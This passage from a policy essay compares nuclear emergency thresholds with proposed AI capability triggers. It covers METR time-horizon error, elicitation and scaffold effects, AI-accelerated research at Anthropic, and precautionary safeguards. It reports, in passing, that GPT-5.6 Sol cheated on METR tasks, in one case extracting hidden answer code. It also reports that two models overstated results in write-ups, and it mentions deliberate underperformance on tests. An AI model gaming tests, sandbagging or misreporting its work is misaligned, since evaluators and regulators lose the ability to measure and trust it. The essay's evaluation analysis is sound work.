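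METR's older task set would have been unsuitable for a trigger at a 40-hour horizon by NEI's 110 percent standard for radiation monitors, because 40 hours is 250 percent of the task set's 16-hour limit. A plant that installs a monitor with a wider range can expect it to cover the same accidents for years, but AI evaluators who double the range of their tasks gain only 3.6 months at the current pace.

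### How few independent measurements exist

Costa set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones, found that the public record could not support the forecast without strong assumptions, and audited the record instead. The audit covers 62 models, 27 closed and 35 with public weights. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Developers of closed models have largely stopped disclosing enough to estimate compute, and no closed model from 2026 in the sample had an estimate. None of the models with public weights had a METR horizon. There is therefore little public evidence to show how much compute corresponds to a worrying level of ability, which is a problem for using compute as a first filter.

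Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record (73 percent) came from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks, procedures and fitting choices, so they can share errors and are not independent confirmations. So few other teams have made comparable measurements that the public evidence can hardly show whether separate teams would put a model on the same side of a threshold. The sample does not include every result, and developers may privately hold much denser data, which a regulator with legal powers could request.

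### A 95/95 bound for a capability score

Evaluators can already bound the sampling error of one model on one kind of task. The 95/95 criterion demands more, since the bound must cover the other errors as well, and must hold for the next model. (A score can also be too low because of weak elicitation, which is a bias that no amount of resampling will reveal.)

Nobody knows a model's true ability, so a regulator would have to define the error as a gap between two measurements, such as the horizon on all tasks and the horizon on private tasks only. Suppose the regulator did this for 26 models and used the largest gap as the bound. If the gaps are independent and come from one stable distribution, the confidence that the largest of n gaps covers at least 95 percent of future cases is

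1 − 0.95^n

For 26 models, that is about 74 percent. Reaching 95 percent confidence takes 59.

The shortage of data is temporary because more models will come. The assumption of a stable distribution is harder to satisfy. A bound based on the usual gap between all tasks and private tasks would have been around 10 percent, and the gap for Opus 4.6 was four times that. Three months after that analysis, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts, and past errors would have been a poor guide to the size of that effect.

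A new transmitter of a familiar type will probably behave like the previous ones because it shares their design. AI developers, by contrast, deliberately change each model, often to improve the abilities that evaluators test, and new training can bring behaviour that earlier models rarely showed. An AI regulator could instead choose a bounding value, as the setpoint standard allows when data are sparse, and set a margin wide enough to cover unfamiliar errors. But the margin would then rest on judgment, which supporters of binding thresholds hoped to keep out of the decision.

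### How far better methods help

Supporters of capability thresholds can reply that random error is the easiest kind of error to fix. In the 200-task example, using about 370 independent tasks instead would narrow the interval around a score of 60 percent enough to exclude 65 percent. Narrowing it to plus or minus 2 points would take about 2,300 tasks. Evaluators can write that many short questions, but probably not that many tasks that each take a skilled person a day or more.

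METR's experience partly supports the reply. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. The intervals for recent models narrowed significantly. But three weeks later METR added Opus 4.6, which had a twelvefold interval. Evaluators may also use fewer tasks as they get longer and more expensive. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it used five tasks, although one of them was a whole dataset on conceptual arguments.

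Better statistical methods have also helped, mostly with older models. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible curve instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Their estimates predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all 12 of their measures. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range that frontier models passed long ago. The curve could flatten again beyond the longest existing tasks, but testing this would require longer tasks.

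Combined indices draw on many tests, so one leaked or faulty test affects the score less. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI used it with three other metrics to show that AI progress had accelerated, but said that few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models. The index also has no everyday unit like hours of human work, so a regulator would struggle to explain why a particular value should count as an emergency.

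METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on an index of this kind and on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted from the published version. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the central estimate as a doubling of the pace of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That interval excludes 1, so the measurement is good enough for a rule that requires a declaration once progress has clearly sped up. If the rule set the threshold at a doubling, the central estimate would have been almost exactly at the threshold, and the measurement could not have shown whether Anthropic had crossed it.

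## How much a score depends on the tester's effort

Random error pushes a test score up about as often as down, but weak elicitation almost always pushes it down. Suppose a model solves 120 of 200 tasks with a clumsy prompt and would solve 150 with a better one. A second team that uses the clumsy prompt will also get about 120. Adding tasks or runs would make the team's estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the underestimate.

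Evaluators usually treat a score as a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model that fails a task might succeed with different instructions, better tools or a larger budget. But a score can overstate ability if the task is flawed or the model guesses, cheats or recalls a leaked answer.

Elicitation can also inflate a score. If evaluators try 50 prompts and report the best result on the same tasks, the best-scoring prompt may just happen to suit those tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting the set-up, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent only for the final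 score. When the number of tasks is fixed, this split can reduce the bias but increases random error. In the 200-task example, about 50 tasks would be left for the score, and the 95 percent interval around a score of 60 percent would widen from 6.8 points either way to 13.6.

### Prompts, tools and agent software

Even a simple prompt can affect a model's score. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, gave maths problems to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, using a prompt from its developer, Z.ai. The prompt asked only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level, but scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also ran its capability tests on American models with some safeguards off, because refusals would have hidden part of their ability.

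Evaluators often call the agent software around a model a scaffold. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how much difference it can make. CORE-Bench gives a model the code and data from a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. The team behind it had built one standard scaffold to compare models fairly, and Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding software. The team checked and got 78 percent. (Correcting grading errors and dropping one impossible task then raised the score to 95.)

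| Model | Standard scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

METR got a very different result with the same model and software. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 the longer time horizon in 50.7 percent of the samples. OpenAI's Codex software gave GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's own scaffold did in only 14.5 percent of samples.

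The CORE-Bench scaffold was probably holding Opus 4.5 back, while METR's was probably already good enough. The CORE-Bench team suspected that detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, were now getting in the way. It also considered that Anthropic might have tuned its newer models to Claude Code. If the instructions were the problem, the gain from a better scaffold depends mostly on how poor the first one was, and evaluators can't know that until they try another.

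In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on the harder tasks was 28 points if he left out runs spoiled by a software fault, and 14 if he counted them as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. He had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for more capable models, but the results did not support this. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

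*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports smaller differences, of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds for the same model. But some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). A scaffold that uses more tokens might do about as well as one that uses fewer when the token limit is high, but much worse when it is low.

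### More attempts

If a model has a probability p of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a task on each try, and the tries are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of solving the task at least once in ten tries. The gain from repeated tries is usually smaller in practice, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it every time.

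McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the gain directly. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models on five tests under two conditions, with five runs per task in each condition and up to 999 submitted answers per run. In one condition the model learned whether each answer was right, and in the other it learned only that its answer had been saved. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. On FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, they added 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without.

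These gains may overstate what a user could get, because a run counted as a success if any answer in it was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most of the tests. In AI research, accepting any correct answer is fair where the model can check its own work, for example by running code and timing it. It is less fair when the model has to choose between research directions, where nobody supplies the right answer.

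### Larger computing budgets

The computing budget matters most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in cybersecurity and software, the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. A capped budget therefore runs out on the longest tasks first, and the evaluators record a failure. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

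On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the best models had a time horizon of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. (AISI measures time horizons at an 80 percent success rate, which is stricter than METR's 50 percent.) If a rule set its threshold at eight hours, the same models would be well below or well above it depending on the token limit.

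Other tests were much less sensitive. McFadyen and colleagues compared the budgets that evaluators normally use with larger ones, averaging over the six models.

| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
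| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large. AISI reports that a tenfold increase from 1 million tokens raised performance on those tests by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, even a budget hundreds of times larger had almost no effect. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its work. Models can do that in much of AI research, so people evaluating AI research ability should probably expect budgets to matter.

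Nobody has found the point at which more tokens stop improving results on the hardest tasks. In AISI's tests on simulated networks, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that four agent systems kept improving their solutions on four benchmarks between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, though each tenfold increase eventually helped less than the one before. On MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI notes that a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

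### Further training

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve a finished model, including prompting, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning (a short period of further training). They estimated that most of these methods improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The models they studied are now obsolete, but the low cost relative to training shows why evaluators can't ignore the possibility that someone will improve a model after it is finished.

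Recent evidence is more limited. METR thought that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI specialised for coding, might use the Codex software much better than GPT-5, but doubted that this would more than double the time horizon. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a larger change between two versions of a model, both named Claude Mythos Preview. The newer version, which AISI received after testing the first, completed the corporate network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A rule would have to tie each test result to a particular set of weights, because a developer may improve a model without changing its name.

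### A bias with no fixed size

Engineers who know that a pressure channel reads 1 unit low add 1 unit to the margin. An AI regulator cannot make a similar fixed correction for weak elicitation, because it lowers some scores much more than others. A 20-fold increase in budget multiplied the best models' cyber horizon by about seven, while METR found that a fourfold increase barely changed its estimate for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Newer models also tend to gain more from large budgets than older ones, so a correction based on past models would probably be too small for the next.

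A very cautious margin has a cost too. Suppose a regulator feared an eight-hour horizon and allowed for a sevenfold bias. It would have to set the trigger at a measured horizon of about 70 minutes. For a model that gained nothing from more effort, the declaration would come almost three doublings early, or about 13 months at the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026. (If a model deliberately underperformed, even that margin might not be enough.)

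### Ability that appears after the test

Opus 4.5 scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, and about a week later the same weights scored 78 percent because somebody had tried different software. If a law had required a declaration at 70 percent, only the second test would have triggered it. Falling prices have a similar effect, because a budget that is prohibitive when evaluators test a model may be affordable to many of its users a year later.

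Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as models and the software around them change. They want each finding to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. For example, a capability result might lapse once anyone showed that new software raised the same model's score by 10 points. If the model's weights were public, the developer could not stop people from using such software or withdraw the model afterwards.

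Developers have partly allowed for this. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that its tests should approximate everything its expected adversary could extract from a model, by using the highest settings, a version that rarely refuses and the best available scaffolds.

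That is a sensible aim, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met it. When METR judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed low risk, it relied partly on OpenAI's assertions about elicitation. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave low marks to the parts of the frameworks where a justification would belong. The median was 17 percent for analysing and evaluating risks, and 21 percent for treating them, which includes comparing results with preset thresholds. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have scored only 39 percent in the first category and 54 percent in the second. These categories cover much besides elicitation, so the marks are weak evidence about the quality of the tests. Stelling and colleagues also point out that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same.

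### Assumed weather and assumed effort

A technician who tries harder will not get a higher reading from a radiation detector for the same release, and later software will not make the gas more radioactive.

Nuclear emergency thresholds depend on assumed weather and isotopes, much as a 2-hour time horizon depends on 2.5 million tokens and a particular scaffold. Errors in the assumed weather can go either way, and the crew can correct for them by measuring the wind. Too little effort in an AI test, however, nearly always understates the model's capability, and evaluators can't measure what the model could do with the best elicitation anyone will ever manage.

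Regulators have a partial guide to how much effort evaluators should put into testing whether a model can automate AI research. The developer's own staff are best placed to automate research with a new model, and the company can find out what software and budgets they use. A regulator could require evaluators to use at least the same software and budgets. The tests would still miss methods the staff might think of later, but the assumed effort would match actual practice.

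### Standard protocols

Supporters of binding thresholds can reply that testers don't have to make the greatest possible effort, as long as they make the same effort for every model. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fixed the scaffold and token budgets so that it could compare models. It acknowledged that its scores on one software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of such choices. AISI keeps its 2.5-million-token cap, even though the cap understates ability, because without it the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. A standard protocol would also let developers know in advance what test they would face, and let a regulator repeat it.

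The objection is that such a score measures the protocol and not the limit of the model's ability. The same set-up may bring out most of one model's ability and much less of another's. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored nine points below the older Opus 4.1 with the standard scaffold, but more than 30 points above it with Claude Code. On AISI's cyber tasks, the past year's progress looks about 60 percent faster with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, so a small fixed budget would most understate the ability of the newest models, which are the ones a trigger is meant to catch. Ndzomga (2026), cited by Starace, tested 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that the order of the models stayed stable while their absolute scores, which a trigger depends on, became harder to predict.

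A protocol could instead standardise the search for a model's best performance. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that grading should always be the same, but that prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to learn what each can do. The protocol would then need a rule for when to stop searching, and McFadyen and colleagues supply a candidate. They calculate how fast the score is still rising at the largest budget, B:

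g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2

g is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in token budget, and anything below 1 counts as a plateau. If a model scores 60 percent with 5 million tokens and 63 percent with 10 million, g is about 10, and the evaluators should keep raising the budget. If it scores 60.2 percent with 10 million, g is about 0.7, and they can stop. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models on a set of 71 cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million.

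Once a score plateaus, a larger budget with the same software won't raise it further, but a different scaffold might, so evaluators would have to repeat the search with at least one other good scaffold. They might also run out of money while the score was still rising, and a binding rule would have to specify what happens then. The rule could follow the nuclear assumption about a release with an unknown start time and treat an unfinished search as a crossed threshold. Developers would then have a reason to pay for a thorough search.

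## What a reading says about harm

Even a perfect test of an AI model would describe only the model. Justifying an emergency declaration would also require evidence of what tends to happen once a model reaches a given score. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has done the equivalent work for radiation, and the nuclear emergency classes are based on doses from that work.

### Where the 1-rem figure comes from

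Each of EPA's Protective Action Guides is a projected dose from a release at which officials should take a particular action to reduce or avoid that dose (*PAG Manual*, 2017). For evacuation or sheltering in the first days of an emergency, the guide is 1 to 5 rem over four days (1 rem is 1,000 millirem), and action should normally begin at 1 rem. That advice dates from at least 1991, when it appeared in NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-72*.

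EPA derived the figure by asking how much radiation an evacuation must spare people to be worth doing. It assumed that if 10,000 people each receive 1 rem, about three will die of cancer as a result. On that assumption, the chance of dying in a traffic accident during an evacuation equals the cancer risk from 0.03 rem, so an evacuation that spared people less than that would probably kill more of them than it saved. Evacuation becomes worth the money only when it spares people a larger dose, between roughly 0.5 and 5 rem depending on how much society will spend to prevent one death, and EPA chose 0.5, the most cautious value in that range.

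EPA rounds the cancer risk from 0.5 rem to about 2 in 10,000. It usually accepts a lifetime risk of at most 1 in 10,000 from the routine operation of a single source, but it considered up to ten times that justifiable in an emergency. It called the choice of 0.5 rem "a subjective judgment". Finally, EPA converted the avoided dose into a projected dose. Because people could shelter indoors instead, evacuating avoids only about half the projected dose, so 0.5 rem avoided corresponds to 1 rem projected.

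NEI set the thresholds for the three release classes at 1, 10 and 100 percent of this figure. The risks below use a newer EPA estimate of about six fatal cancers for every 10,000 people who receive 1 rem.

| Class | Dose | Share of the 1-rem guide | Estimated risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 10 millirem | 1 percent | 6 in a million |
| Site Area Emergency | 100 millirem | 10 percent | 6 in 100,000 |
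| General Emergency | 1,000 millirem | 100 percent | 6 in 10,000 |

An Alert-level dose will almost certainly never harm the person who receives it. The plant declares an Alert mainly so that people are ready if conditions get worse. But a long release leaves less margin below EPA's guide, because the monitor thresholds assume one hour of exposure and the guide covers four days. A steady 10 millirem an hour would add up to 960 millirem over 96 hours.

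### Why a fixed number works when the harm is uncertain

EPA estimates cancer risk at low doses by extrapolating in a straight line from people who received high doses. At about 10 rem and below, studies of exposed populations can't show how large the risk is, and EPA accepts that there may be none. EPA derived its evacuation guide from a 1980 estimate of three deaths per 10,000 people per rem, and now uses about six. By the same reasoning, doubling the estimate should roughly halve the dose at which evacuation becomes worthwhile, but the guide stayed at 1 rem.

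EPA could set an evacuation threshold of 1 rem without knowing how many people that dose would kill. It only needed to know that evacuating would probably do more good than harm, and a wide range of thresholds was defensible. The avoided dose of 0.5 rem is well above the 0.03 rem at which traffic deaths cancel the benefit, and a twofold error in the cancer risk doesn't change that. Nobody doubts that larger doses are worse. At 50 to 100 rem, far above the evacuation threshold, a few people begin to feel sick, and a dose of 320 to 450 rem kills half of those who get no medical treatment.

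EPA also lets officials weigh the circumstances when deciding how to respond. It describes the guides as guidelines and says they do not separate safe conditions from unsafe ones. In dangerous weather, officials may accept a projected dose up to five times higher before evacuating people, and up to ten times higher for people who are also hard to move. So the plant's declaration follows a fixed threshold, but officials still use judgment in deciding whether to evacuate.

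### From a test score to faster research

A score in automated AI research points to harm only if it reflects ability at real research, that ability speeds up a company's work, the faster work produces better models sooner, and those models arrive before the safeguards they need. Karnofsky worried about the last step. There is evidence on whether AI speeds up work and whether models are improving faster, but nobody has an estimate of the harm from faster improvement comparable to EPA's estimate of deaths per rem.

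Even a large gain on one kind of work may do little for the whole. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, of which three go on writing code and seven on choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, the project takes about 7.4 weeks, and the company works only 1.36 times as fast. (Researchers might use the spare time to run more experiments, in which case the gain would be larger.)

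*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) was a careful early study of real work by METR, and its result contradicted what most people expected. METR gave 16 developers 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI. Many of them were using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that led METR's first time-horizon measurements at about 50 minutes. A good score on self-contained tasks evidently didn't guarantee a benefit to experts working on large projects they knew well.

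By February, METR (2026) had newer data on how AI affects developers' speed, from a follow-up trial of 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, with an interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. New recruits were about 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because some developers had refused to join rather than work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

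That result makes it harder to calibrate a test. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so it gets harder to make the comparison that would link a score to a real speed-up.

Asking the staff is easier but less reliable, as the developers' mistaken estimates show. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of model use. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research well before it could do all of it.

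### Acceleration inside companies

METR's later assessment of Anthropic measured the pace of improvement directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

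The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

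METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but called that judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, for example, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. METR also acknowledged that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of what they saw.

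This is the best evidence so far that AI can speed up AI development. It is much weaker evidence that a test score can predict when that will happen, because it covers one company and measures the speed-up after it happened.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more compute and organisational investment. Unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic had clearly sped up, though AI wrote most of the code at both companies. Anthropic had reported in September that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions.

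The contrast may not last. In an interview that The News International published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The two companies also measure progress with different indices, and an outside evaluator examined only Anthropic's. But a trigger based on the share of code that AI writes would have gone off at both companies, and by one company's own account, it would have been a false alarm there in October.

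A test of inventive research would have produced the opposite error. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about the ability to invent.

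If a law had required a declaration when a model matched the human method, neither result would have come close to triggering one. Yet within weeks of that test, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. One method is a small sample, but the test results and METR's estimate are compatible. A company can speed up a great deal because AI does the engineering and runs the experiments, while people still supply most of the important ideas. A threshold for full automation would miss that period, and a threshold for coding ability might be crossed long before it.

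### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes made since the previous report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that can do the work of the company's entire research staff, including engineers, for a similar price. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the baseline.

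Anthropic attached several conditions to the doubling. It compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration if it continues. The policy applies if the company either observes or expects such a doubling.

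The August risk report put the leading indicators at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the unpublished version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that it seemed plausible the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

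METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed what it called an early warning threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. The people with the best access therefore thought that the models might have crossed the threshold while the danger remained low, which is roughly the situation of a nuclear plant at an Alert.

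Anthropic changed its position over two weeks. In the October 26 version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), prepared for a planned sale of shares, the company warned investors, as Zinner recounts, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

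The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had determined the threshold was met. It cited its expectations for future models and the speed at which its work was advancing overall, not the observed abilities of the models it already had. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. In the amended filing, Anthropic does not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

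The two November statements are consistent, because the system card concerned a single model and the filing concerned the direction of the company's research, but they would be confusing as the output of an alarm. A regulator would have received a declaration if its rule covered expected acceleration, but not if it covered only models that had crossed the threshold. A regulator that did receive one could not have told from the filing why it came on November 10 and not in August.

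Anthropic had a good reason to act on a forecast. Benchmark scores come out after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a doubling to show up in the scores will declare it late. Nuclear practice also relies on forecasts. EPA's guide is a projected dose, and an Emergency Director should declare early when a plant is about to cross a threshold. Those forecasts suit a binding rule because the method exists in advance. Another engineer with the same monitor reading, wind speed and assumed isotopes can repeat the calculation and get nearly the same dose. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's forecast because the supporting evidence isn't public.

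A rule about expected acceleration would need to specify the index, the baseline period, how far ahead to look, and how likely the doubling must be. Each choice can determine whether a company must make a declaration. Suppose a company's pace is now 1.8 times the baseline and rising by 10 percent a quarter. It will reach 1.98 times the baseline in three months and 2.18 times in six, so the company must make a declaration if the rule covers the next six months but not if it covers only the next three.

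The choice of baseline matters even more. Anthropic estimated the acceleration for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, by comparing growth in its index before and after a chosen date. Growth rose by a factor of 1.86 when that date was the release of Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.28 when it was the release of Opus 4.6. A company that could choose the date after seeing the data could therefore report more or less than a doubling without falsifying anything.

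Supporters of binding thresholds can fairly reply that EPA's number also rests on a subjective judgment. But EPA made its judgment once, in public, before any particular accident. Anthropic made its own when the result arrived, which is when a company has most at stake. In this case the company judged against its apparent interest, since the admission was hardly good news for a share sale, but a rule can't count on that. (Securities law may also have encouraged candour, as companies can be liable for misleading investors.)

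The declaration did little by itself. Anthropic said it was evaluating the implications and would publish more. Its policy describes plans for this stage, including recording critical AI development activity, searching the records for threats from staff and AI systems, and testing its models' alignment more systematically. In the policy, Anthropic also recommends tougher measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

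### Acting because a test cannot rule out danger

A developer can also handle a weak link between a score and harm by adopting safeguards when its tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, without waiting for them to confirm it. Anthropic took this approach, called precautionary activation, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It couldn't rule out that the model could substantially help someone with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

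In one of Anthropic's trials, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25 percent on average, compared with about 63 percent for those with Opus 4. This improvement of about 2.5 times doesn't show that anyone could carry out such a plan, but it was too large to dismiss. Anthropic had ruled out the danger for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. It made the model's weights harder to steal, added filters to block help with such weapons, and released the model. It said it might relax these measures if it later found that Opus 4 had not reached the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, didn't need these measures.

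A nuclear Alert resembles precautionary activation because the plant also acts before anyone has shown harm, but engineers chose how early the plant acts. An Alert comes at a hundredth of the dose at which evacuation begins, and anyone who thinks that too cautious can argue for a fiftieth. With precautionary activation, nobody knows how far the model is from real danger. The safeguards start when test results stop being reassuring, which depends on the tests as much as on the model. If two companies have identical models and one has only an easy quiz, which its model passes, that company must act, while the other need not if it has a harder test that the model fails.

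That gives developers a reason to build harder tests, which is useful as long as the tests resemble the real danger. It also means the trigger may never reset. A nuclear plant can end an Alert when the release stops, but a company that can't clear one model with its tests probably won't be able to clear more capable successors. A government that received a precautionary declaration for every new model would soon learn nothing from them, and would need a further threshold to recognize when the situation had changed.

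The greater the burden of a precaution, the more evidence it needs, and this is the part of EPA's method that transfers best to AI. EPA started from the harm an evacuation does and worked back to the dose that justifies it. A regulator could do the same for AI without knowing exactly how harm rises with a capability score. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, one of the figures Karnofsky used. The response costs in this example are invented. If notifying the government costs $1 million and reduces the expected damage by 1 percent, it is worth doing when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 1,000. If a pause costs $1 billion and reduces the expected damage by 10 percent, the chance has to exceed 1 in 10. On these figures, a regulator who can't tell whether a doubled pace of research carries a 1 percent or a 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe should require the notification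 but not the pause.

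## Continuous monitoring and occasional testing

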